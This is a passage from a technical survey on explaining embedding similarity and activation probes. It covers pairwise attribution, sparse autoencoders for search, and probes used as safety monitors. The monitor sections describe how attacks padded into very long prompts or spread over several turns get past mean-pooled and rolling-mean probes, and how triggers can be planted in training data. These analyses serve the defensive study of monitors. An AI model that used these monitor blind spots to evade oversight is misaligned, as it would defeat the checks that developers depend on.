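$$e(x) - e(x_0) = J_x\,(x - x_0), \qquad J_x \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial e}{\partial x}\big(x_0 + \tfrac{n}{N}(x - x_0)\big)$$

The same holds for the second text. Taking the dot product of the two changes gives

$$\big(e(x) - e(x_0)\big) \cdot \big(e(y) - e(y_0)\big) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (x - x_0)_i\, \big(J_x^\top J_y\big)_{ij}\, (y - y_0)_j$$

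Here $i$ and $j$ run over every coordinate of every token vector. Two texts of 20 tokens each, with 768 coordinates per token, have about 236 million $(i, j)$ pairs. Summing the entries for each pair of tokens gives a 20 × 20 matrix with the same total. The derivation requires the model to encode each text separately. In a cross-encoder, the gradient for one text would depend on the other, and the two Jacobians would no longer separate.

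The calculation takes a lot of compute. A Jacobian requires one backward pass per output coordinate, so two texts with 768-dimensional embeddings require 1,536 passes at each of the integral's $N$ steps. Opitz and colleagues also describe BiLRP, which replaces the averaged gradients with rules for passing relevance back through each layer. It also ends in a product of two matrices.

### The reference input

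Multiplying out the left-hand side of the last equation gives

$$s(x, y) - s(x_0, y) - s(x, y_0) + s(x_0, y_0)$$

The attributions in the matrix add up to the similarity only if the reference scores zero with every text, which requires $e(x_0) = e(y_0) = 0$. Suppose the reference has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and the two texts have $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. The dot product of the two texts is 8, but the attributions add up to $(2, 1) \cdot (1, 2) = 4$, which is only half of the score.

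Ready-made embedding models have no such reference, because they rescale every embedding to length 1, which is impossible for the zero vector. Möller and colleagues therefore used a row of padding tokens as the reference and subtracted its embedding from every other embedding. They also replaced the cosine with the dot product, then fine-tuned the modified model.

They report a loss of 1.7 points for their best model, based on the correlation between its cosines and human similarity ratings, which fell from 87.6 to 85.9 (multiplied by 100). But the attributions explain the dot product, and its correlation with the ratings was 82.6, about 5 points below the standard model. For one model without earlier training on sentence similarity, the cosine correlation fell from 86.1 to 77.7.

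In the adjusted model, any gap between the matrix's total and the score comes from using a finite number of steps, so the numerical error is easy to measure. For layer 9 of the main model, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for earlier layers the errors had not begun to converge after 2,500. In a RoBERTa model of the same depth, 2,500 steps reduced the error to about 0.01 even for the input.

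Users of an unmodified model can compute the same matrix, but its total only approximates the score. According to Opitz and colleagues, the approximate attributions correlate well enough with the exact ones. The gap, $s(x_0, y) + s(x, y_0) - s(x_0, y_0)$, takes only three extra dot products to calculate, so it is worth reporting with each explanation.

### Reading the matrix

In one example from Möller and colleagues, the model matched "coffee" with "coffee" and "not … good" with "bad". The few brightest cells in such a picture, which readers naturally focus on, can give a badly wrong impression of a particular score, because many small positive and negative terms make up the rest. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5% of cells added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Getting the standard deviation below 5 points required at least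 78% of the cells.

Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct, but the proof covers only their total. Another reference input, or another path from the reference to the text, would generally give a different matrix with an equally correct total, so a small error in the total doesn't show that any one cell is right. The later survey, which Möller co-wrote, is more careful and recommends treating each method's output as one piece of evidence. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* similarly says that its token attributions do not establish that changing a token would change what the system retrieves. Testing this requires changing the token and running the search again.

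### Images and captions

CLIP, which matches images with captions, has a separate encoder for each. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such models. (Moeller is the same researcher as Möller.) The derivation hardly changes, because the two Jacobians can come from different networks. The result is one number for each pair of image patch and caption token. Adding up each patch's values for the "dog" tokens gives a map of where in the image the model matches the word.

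The researchers left the models unmodified and used a black image and a row of padding tokens as references, assuming that both score near zero. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this. Comparing two captions for the same image removes part of the problem, because the terms that don't involve the caption cancel.

To test the maps, Moeller and colleagues selected an object's name in the caption and checked whether the patch with the highest value fell inside the box people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's CLIP model and about 3,500 pairs from the COCO dataset, it did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for a simpler gradient method and 38.1% for multiplying the hidden vectors of patches and tokens directly.

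This test measures the model and the method together. If CLIP recognises a tennis racket by the court around it, a faithful map would highlight the court and fail the test. Deleting patches tests the method more directly, although pictures with missing patches are unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers removed the highest-valued patches first, the similarity fell faster with this method than with any of the others.

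The method also showed that CLIP penalises mismatches. In pictures with two different objects, the attribution between an object's name and its own region was positive 97.1% of the time, while that between its name and the other object's region was negative 65.6% of the time. The researchers also replaced one object in the caption with a plausible wrong one in 100 COCO pairs. Both the similarity and the attribution to the object's region fell in 95.2% of the pairs. On a larger set of automatically written captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% and the attribution in 74.1%.

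Performance varied a lot by object. In a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". About half of the worst failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. The training captions may do little to teach the model to tell such objects apart.

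### When cosines are arbitrary

Pairwise attribution takes the similarity score as given. But the score itself can depend on an accident of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for recommender systems, which learn one set of vectors for users and another for items and predict a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which stretches or shrinks each coordinate. Multiplying every item vector $v$ by $D$ and every user vector $u$ by its inverse leaves all predictions unchanged:

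$$(D^{-1}u) \cdot (Dv) = u^\top D^{-1} D\, v = u \cdot v$$

Suppose two items have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and a user has $(4, 2)$. The user's scores for the items are 6 and 2, and the cosine between the items is 0. With $D = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the items become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ and the user becomes $(2, 2)$. The scores are still 6 and 2, but the cosine between the items is now

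$$\frac{2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.6$$

Someone using the cosines to find similar items would call these two unrelated in the first version and fairly similar in the second, although both versions make identical recommendations.

Whether training determines $D$ depends on the penalty for large weights. Steck and colleagues studied two common penalties for linear models. The first applies to the product of the two sets of weights, which $D$ doesn't affect, so every choice of $D$ is an equally good solution. One permitted choice makes the cosine between any two different items zero. The second penalty applies to each set separately, so it changes when $D$ stretches one set, and the solution is unique apart from rotations. Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the cosines measure similarity in meaning well, and the researchers leave open whether they do.

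A neural embedding model that uses the same encoder for both texts doesn't have this problem, because any matrix that stretches one vector must also be applied to the other, which changes their dot product. The problem can arise when separate query and document encoders are trained on dot products between queries and documents, and someone then compares documents with each other. It can also arise when someone uses hidden states from a model trained for another purpose.

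*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrates the second case on two small image classifiers. Cain multiplied the last hidden state by an invertible matrix and the output layer's weights by its inverse. All predictions stayed the same, but cosines between hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both networks, the change typically replaced one or two of an image's ten nearest neighbours (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 between the lists before and after). Because Cain chose the matrices, the experiment shows that cosines can change without affecting predictions, but not how arbitrary they are after ordinary training.

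### Training on normalised vectors

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If developers rescale the vectors to length 1 inside the training objective, as they do for CLIP and many sentence encoders, $D$ is no longer a free choice, because stretching a coordinate would give the vectors the wrong length. Rescaling them after training doesn't help, because the cosines already reflect whichever $D$ the training produced. Steck and colleagues also list training on cosines as a remedy, so the two papers partly agree.

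Bouhsine's proof needs one more condition. For a vector $v$ of length 1 to keep its length, $\sum_i D_{ii}^2 v_i^2$ must equal 1. Bouhsine assumes that this forces every stretched coordinate to be zero, but stretching one coordinate can make up for shrinking another. The two item vectors from the example, rescaled to length 1, are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. If the squares of $D$'s entries are 1.5 and 0.5, both vectors keep their length, since $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, but the cosine between them rises from 0 to $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$. Adding a third vector, $(1, 0)$, rules out this $D$ because the new vector's length would become 1.22. The result therefore holds if the vectors point in sufficiently varied directions, as those of a large document collection almost certainly do.

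Rotations remain possible even then. A rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so

$$(Ru) \cdot (Rv) = u^\top R^\top R\, v = u \cdot v$$

Rotating every embedding changes no length, no cosine and no ranking, but it changes what each coordinate contains. Suppose the first coordinate encodes a text's topic and the second its tone. After a rotation by 45 degrees, a change of topic alone moves both coordinates equally. A training objective that depends only on dot products can't favour one version over the other, so it gives no reason to expect that coordinate 212 means something by itself, or that it means the same in two training runs. (Details of the architecture or the optimiser may still favour some coordinates.)

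The table shows which measurements each change affects. The first column assumes separate encoders trained on dot products.

| Measurement | Stretching by $D$ and its inverse | Rotating all vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of a query and a document | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pairwise attribution of that dot product | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cosine between two documents | Changes | Unchanged |
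| Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Changes | Unchanged, if the dictionary rotates too |
| Single coordinates | Scale changes | Content changes |

Pairwise attribution withstands both because it uses the embeddings only through $J_x^\top J_y$, in which the extra matrices cancel.

### Sparse autoencoders on embeddings

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for meaningful directions in embeddings instead of relying on the coordinates. In one of the first applications to text embeddings, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained separate SAEs for astronomy and machine learning, using OpenAI embeddings of about 420,000 paper abstracts from the two fields (*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The main versions had 3,072 to 9,216 features. Some features responded to scientific topics and others to qualities such as humorous writing or criticism of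 a theory.

GPT-4o labelled each feature, and a smaller model used the label to predict which other abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between the predictions and the real activations was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the SAE, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. Smaller SAEs scored higher, probably because their features are broader and easier to describe.

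A year later, in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) tested how much the reconstruction changes a search system's behaviour. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from SimLM, a retrieval model, and ran searches with the reconstructed vectors. The table gives their results for different numbers of active features. The reconstruction error is divided by the error from always predicting the average embedding. Search quality is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for a query if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. The rank correlation compares the new order of passages with the original one. The last column is for a test in which a language model had to pick out, from ten passages, the one that did not activate a feature.

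| Active features | Reconstruction error | Search quality | Rank correlation | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | – | 0.411 | – | – |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.328 | 0.93 | 86% |
| 48 | 0.16 | 0.338 | 0.94 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.347 | 0.95 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.371 | 0.96 | 76% |

With more active features, the reconstruction keeps more of the search quality (90% instead of 80%), but the individual features become harder to interpret.

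Reconstruction error is a poor measure of this loss because a search uses only the order of the scores. If an SAE added the same vector $c$ to every document embedding $z$, each document's score for a query $q$ would change from $q \cdot z$ to $q \cdot z + q \cdot c$, and the order would stay the same however large the error. Search quality is also an imperfect measure, because it is measured against human labels. An SAE could preserve search quality while returning different, equally relevant passages, which would make it a poor description of the original model.

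Comparing the ranking with the original model's avoids both problems, but a correlation over a long list is a poor measure of agreement among the top results. On one set of queries, the SAE with 32 active features had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original model, while nDCG for the top ten results fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

Park and colleagues also asked people to predict which of two passages the model had ranked higher, given the query, the passages and the feature descriptions. Participants were right in 90% to 94% of cases. Some of this accuracy may reflect their own judgement of relevance, since they could read the passages. But they were also right in 92% of cases where the model had ranked another passage above the one labelled as the answer, which judging relevance alone would not explain.

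### Explaining a score with features

An SAE turns a similarity into another sum over pairs. If we leave out the constant vector and the reconstruction error, the score of query $q$ and document $z$ is

$$q \cdot z \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\, f_j(z)\; d_i \cdot d_j$$

where $f_i(q)$ and $f_j(z)$ are the strengths of the features and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their dictionary vectors. With 32 active features on each side, there are 1,024 terms, and at most 32 of them involve a feature that both texts share. The others can matter too. If two different features have a cosine of 0.3 and a strength of 2 each, they contribute 1.2, more than a shared feature with a strength of 1 in both texts. A list of shared features is easy to read, but it is complete only if the dictionary vectors are at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

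Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, explain a match by listing the features that the query and document share. To test how much these features matter, they projected the document's original embedding onto the space that the shared features span, removed that part, and computed the similarity again. The similarity fell on all seven datasets. It rose when they kept only that part, and also when they instead removed features that were active in the document but not shared with the query.

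The direction of these changes is unsurprising, because a feature that is active in the query usually points partly the same way as the query. Their sizes are more informative, since removing the features that Xetrieval selected lowered the similarity more, on average, than removing the same number of ordinary SAE features.

Xetrieval differs from an ordinary SAE in how it finds shared features. A language model writes a summary of each training document, a description of its uses, and a set of questions and answers. Small networks learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding, and the SAE extracts features from the predictions as well. For a question about Karl Marx's account of profit, an ordinary SAE listed "detailed explanations of concepts" as a shared feature, while Xetrieval listed "surplus value and capitalist profit". However, that feature was active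 only in the predicted embeddings, not in the embedding the search system uses. The removal test is therefore essential, because without it a plausible description could refer to something that had no part in the score.

### Steering a search

Features can also change what a search returns. Adding a feature's dictionary vector to the query changes each document's score in proportion to how far the document points in the same direction:

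$$(q + \alpha d_i) \cdot z = q \cdot z + \alpha\, (d_i \cdot z)$$

Suppose two documents score 0.70 and 0.65, and their dot products with $d_i$ are 0.1 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.75 and 0.85, and the second document moves ahead. Rescaling the new query to length 1 divides both scores by the same number, so the order stays the same.

O'Neill and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to rewrite the query. For 50 queries in each field, they removed one of the query's features and strengthened an unrelated one. Another language model then used the old and new results to choose which of five features had gone up or down. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the choice was about 20% more accurate for feature edits than for rewritten queries. Editing the vector can apparently change one property while disturbing the rest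 of the query less than rewriting does.

To steer embeddings for a whole task, Cai and colleagues used 30% of a dataset's queries to find features that relevant pairs shared more often than irrelevant ones, then tested those features on the remaining queries. Weakening these features lowered search quality on most datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening the same number of other features lowered search quality. The exception was a collection of short tweets on many subjects, which may have no common set of useful features. The method requires access to the embeddings, so outsiders can't apply it to a search service that returns only rankings or scores.

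### Embeddings in safety work

Developers can use embeddings to remove near-duplicates from training data, filter out documents that resemble known dangerous material, or flag prompts that resemble known attacks. These systems usually act when a similarity exceeds a threshold, so a test of an SAE or any other change to the embeddings should count the pairs that the change moves across the threshold, not just check the order of the scores. These uses also compare documents with documents or prompts with prompts, and an encoder trained only to match queries with documents may give arbitrary cosine similarities for such pairs.

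A pairwise explanation can show why such a system flagged a text. If a harmless prompt matches a known attack mainly because both have the same unusual layout, the matrix should have its largest values where the layouts match. Removing the layout and embedding the prompt again would confirm this. Negation is another likely source of false alarms. Opitz and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that embedding models don't account for it well enough, including a test in which most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A warning against mixing two chemicals could therefore have an embedding similar to that of instructions for mixing them.

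The explanation shows only what the flagged text and the example have in common according to the model, which doesn't establish that the text is harmful. It is also harder to explain why the filter missed a text, because there is no obvious example to compare it with. The researcher has to choose one that the text should have matched.

SAE features can help when there is no known example to compare with. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass documents through a language model and record each SAE feature's highest activation in the text. These values form an embedding with about 65,000 coordinates, most of them labeled. They compared how often each feature appeared in different collections of text and found, for instance, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. In the training data of the language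 model Tulu 3, they found that math problems in a particular format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the trained model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

This phrase is harmless, but someone could plant a harmful trigger in training data in the same way. To test this kind of search, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE embeddings revealed the patterns, while a language model that read the whole collection found them in only some of ten shuffled versions of it. The features describe how the reading model represents a text, so they can reveal a pattern in another model's outputs but not what happened inside that model.

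A similar caution applies when developers use embeddings to trace an output to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that retrieves the training documents most similar to its output, as measured with its own internal vectors. The paper makes clear that this shows similarity, not causation. A document can closely resemble an answer without having influenced it, for example if the model learned the same thing from thousands of others. To establish influence, researchers would have to estimate how the model would have answered without that document in its training data.

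## Probes used as monitors

A linear probe has an output direction, which an embedding model lacks. But developers fit the probe to the hidden states of a finished model, so the model itself doesn't use that direction. A high score shows only that a hidden state resembles those of the positive training examples in the respects the probe learned to use. To identify these, researchers have to work out which parts of a text raised the score and what the probe's weights mean.

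### From token scores to one score

Most probes score the hidden state at every token, and a pooling rule combines the scores. Kramár and colleagues compared several rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ at the probed layer, a linear probe with mean pooling computes (up to a constant)

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It passes each hidden state through a small MLP, which gives $y_j$, and then computes

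$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_k \frac{\sum_j e^{q_k \cdot y_j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_k \cdot y_j}}$$

Here $k$ runs over the probe's own attention heads, which are separate from those of the language model. The learned vector $q_k$ sets a token's weight, and $v_k$ sets its score. A rule called MultiMax keeps only the highest score for each attention head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_k \max_j\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

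The max of rolling means combines the two. It takes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. For one attention head,

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

An earlier rule uses a moving average. At each token, it adds half of the token's score to half of the previous average, and the highest average becomes the probe's score.

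### Short training texts and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to train most of their probes and to choose the thresholds. They then tested the probes on attack requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories, and on ordinary coding requests padded in the same way to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The table gives the results, with a prompted language model for comparison. The last column combines the errors on all nine test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

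| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

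Mean pooling fails on long texts because the other tokens dilute the evidence of an attack. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 1.5, so the monitor flags the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is almost −1, so the monitor misses it.

Attention only delays this. If each attack token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack holds 80% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and the score is 3.0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it holds 4% of the weight, and the score is −0.8. (The paper's text describes the attention probe as raising too many alarms on long inputs, but its results show the opposite.)

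Taking a maximum avoids dilution but lets any token cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. A version of MultiMax with 20 attention heads raised false alarms on 82% of the long ordinary requests. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum reduces the problem, because a single token can then decide the score only if it has most of the weight in its window.

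Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The pooling rule mattered much more than the random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and choosing the one that did best on validation data lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points in the median case. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points, from 6.4% to 2.5% for typical starting points.

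The probe with rolling means still missed 26% of attacks that build up over several turns, while the prompted Flash model missed 14%. Such attacks may not leave strong evidence in any single window, although a hidden state can carry information from earlier turns.

### When the evidence is spread out

The best rule for combining information across tokens depends on what the probe has to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious real-world harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, mean pooling and a rule that weights tokens by their scores worked best. Taking the maximum score or the maximum of rolling means worked nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues but worse elsewhere, and using only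 the last token worked poorly on every set.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires its whole context, whereas the maximum score depends on its most alarming part. In the long Gemini prompts, however, a short request was enough to make the whole prompt an attack.

The attention probe's average AUROC was above 0.95 on the development datasets, which came from different sources than its synthetic training data. But a monitor operates at one threshold. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations in the test datasets, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model detected 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

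Monitors can combine probes with language models. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than the probe alone even when the language model did worse than the probe, so the two apparently make different mistakes. The Gemini cascade replaces the probe's verdict with Flash's instead of averaging them. Error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash and rose when more did, but most of the differences could be due to chance.

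Explaining an alarm from such a system requires knowing which stage produced it. When the Gemini cascade sends a request on to the language model, the probe's token scores explain why the request was sent on, but the language model produces the verdict.

### Which tokens produced the score

Every rule above lets a researcher divide the probe's score among tokens so that the shares add up to it exactly. The rules differ in how much a researcher can learn from the shares about the effect of changing a token. In the table, the probe has one attention head, $s_j$ is a token's score, and $a_j$ is its attention weight, scaled so that the weights add up to one.

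| Pooling rule | Share of token $j$ | What the share leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $s_j / n$ | Nothing, if the number of tokens stays the same |
| Attention | $a_j s_j$ | The token's effect on the other tokens' weights |
| Maximum | $s_j$ for the highest token, 0 for the rest | The token that would take its place |
| Max of rolling means | As for attention, within the winning window | Changes in weights, and the next-best window |
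| Moving average | Half the score at the winning position, a quarter of the one before, and so on | The next-best position |

Only mean pooling makes the shares exact in the stronger sense. If one token's score falls by 3, the mean over $n$ tokens falls by $3/n$, whatever the other tokens contain.

An attention probe can reverse the sign of a token's effect. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores of 2 and 1. The total is 1.9, of which the second token contributes 0.1. But dropping it from the average raises the total to 2. In general, dropping token $j$ lowers the score by

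$$\frac{a_j\,(s_j - f)}{1 - a_j}$$

where $f$ is the total for that attention head. A token therefore supports a high score only if its own score is above the average. Under a maximum, an explanation can name one token with a score of 5 when a second token scores 4.9, so that removing the first changes almost nothing. Listing the runners-up avoids this mistake.

Each share of the probe's score belongs to a token position but may not reflect the word at that position. By a middle layer, attention has already moved information between tokens, so a high score at a full stop may come from the sentence before it. Deleting a word also changes the hidden states of every later token, so a researcher has to edit the text and run the monitored model again to find out which words mattered.

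A linear probe's score also splits exactly by component. McKenzie and colleagues take the residual stream before normalisation, which avoids the divisor that complicates direct attribution in reward models. Each token's score is therefore the sum of the contributions of earlier attention blocks and MLPs along $w$. The stronger Gemini probes pass each hidden state through an MLP first, so they have no single output direction to project components onto, although their scores still divide among positions.

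### Weights and patterns

It is tempting to treat a linear probe's weight vector as the direction in which the model represents harm. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, explain why this can be wrong, citing a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates,

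$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and $n$ depends on something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. The best weights are $w = (1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$ recovers the signal perfectly. Someone who read the weights as a description of harm would conclude that a high $x_2$ is evidence against it. In fact, $x_2$ contains no information about harm, and the probe uses it only to subtract the noise from $x_1$. When a request changes from harmless to harmful, the hidden state moves along $(1, 0)$.

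The direction of this movement can be recovered from the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how the coordinates vary together. The result is the probe's activation pattern, $a = \mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$. If $s$ and $n$ are independent with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

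The pattern correctly points along $(1, 0)$. Its cosine with the weights is 0.71. If the second coordinate held only a third of the noise, $x_2 = n/3$, the best weights would be $(1, -3)$ and the cosine would fall to 0.32.

Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a language model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict which states would produce the correct answer, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, or 150 in total. At the main layers, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.80 for a Qwen model.

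| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference between class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second row is less surprising than it looks. For a probe fitted by least squares without a penalty, the weights satisfy

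$$\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = p\,(1 - p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $y$ is the label, $p$ is the share of positive examples, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. The pattern then matches the difference between the means exactly. Mehrafarin and Konstas used logistic regression with a penalty, so their match is only approximate, but it mostly confirms the algebra. It means that researchers can skip the covariance matrix and simply subtract the means.

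The main findings are the low cosines in the first row and the instability of the weights, which differed noticeably across the five runs even though the runs used overlapping sets of questions from the same task. An explanation based on the weights would have changed with the choice of training questions, while one based on the means would hardly have changed.

### Detecting, explaining and steering

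For detection, the probe's weights are the right vector to use. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 3, reading along $(1, 0)$ gives $s + n$, which has an AUROC of 0.59, while reading along $(1, -1)$ gives an AUROC of 1.

The weights are also the right vector for explaining why one text got its score, because the score is the dot product with them. But the explanation can contain large terms that have nothing to do with the concept. If one component adds $n$ to the first coordinate and another adds $n$ to the second, attribution gives them $+n$ and $-n$, which both look important but cancel out.

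The difference between the class means is better than a probe's weights for explaining how the monitored model's hidden states change with the concept. The same caution applies to ranking single coordinates by the size of their weights. Xu and colleagues chose their "value neurons" this way, which could favour coordinates that only cancel noise.

The difference between means is also the first choice for steering. Adding $(1, 0)$ to a hidden state imitates what happens when a request becomes harmful. Adding the probe's weights, $(1, -1)$, also changes the formality coordinate and may produce a combination that no real text would. The probe's score can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it rises in both, and rises faster per unit of length when the probe's own weights are added. A steering experiment therefore has to measure the model's behaviour.

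In a related use, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to identify birds without relying on the background. They penalised any change in the output when the hidden state moved along a "background" direction. Using the difference between the mean hidden states for land and water backgrounds as this direction gave better results than the probes they tested. They computed the difference from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so little else differed between the two groups.

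Without controls for other differences between the groups, the difference between their means includes those differences too. McKenzie and colleagues found that the first synthetic examples GPT-4o generated relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they varied the prompts and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise. A probe trained on the original examples might have learned those words, and the class means would also have reflected them.

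Steering can fail even with a good estimate of the direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of the unsuccessful hidden states from the average of the successful ones, which requires knowing the correct answers. Rotating the model's last hidden state towards the question's own direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Rotating it towards the average direction for the whole task gave 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without steering, even though probes could separate successful from unsuccessful states across questions.

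The direction can also depend on what the monitored model has been asked to do. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the message, and read the probe there. They then discarded the instruction so that it did not affect the reply. They tested each probe on a dataset of attacks left out of its training. Asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUROC of a Llama model's probe by 3.8 points on average, and asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. Appending an unrelated fact lowered it by 0.1 points.

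In a Gemma model, the instruction also made the directions for different kinds of attack more similar. A probe trained on some sources and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. A weight vector from one setting may therefore poorly describe how the same model represents harm in another. David and Fomin do not conclude that their probes detect harm itself, and they cite earlier work in which probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data had learned trigger words.

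### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

A probe has no vocabulary of its own. The quickest way to put its direction into words is to project it onto the monitored model's vocabulary with that model's unembedding, as VocabProj does for SAE features.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tried this on linear probes that predict whether a step of mathematical reasoning can be removed without losing the correct answer. The probes were right for 75% to 86% of steps, depending on the model and dataset. But the tokens were meaningless at every layer of all five models, on both datasets. At one layer, the top tokens included "accommodating", "imaginative" and fragments of code, and at another they were mostly three-digit numbers.

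Several explanations are possible:

- The importance of a reasoning step may have no corresponding word.
- Directions in earlier layers may not line up with the unembedding, which is the usual weakness of the logit lens.
- The weights may mostly cancel noise. These probes used all layers at once, so the weights for one layer might serve only to correct another.

Unembedding the difference between the class means at each layer would test the last explanation, and the Jacobian lens would address the second. The failure therefore doesn't show that the vocabulary is useless for all probes. A probe for a topic with its own words, such as cyberattacks, might do better.

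### Top-activating examples

The standard way to interpret an SAE feature is to read the texts that activate it most, which does not require an output vocabulary. Researchers can do the same for a probe if they rank the texts by the dot product of the model's activations with the probe's direction.

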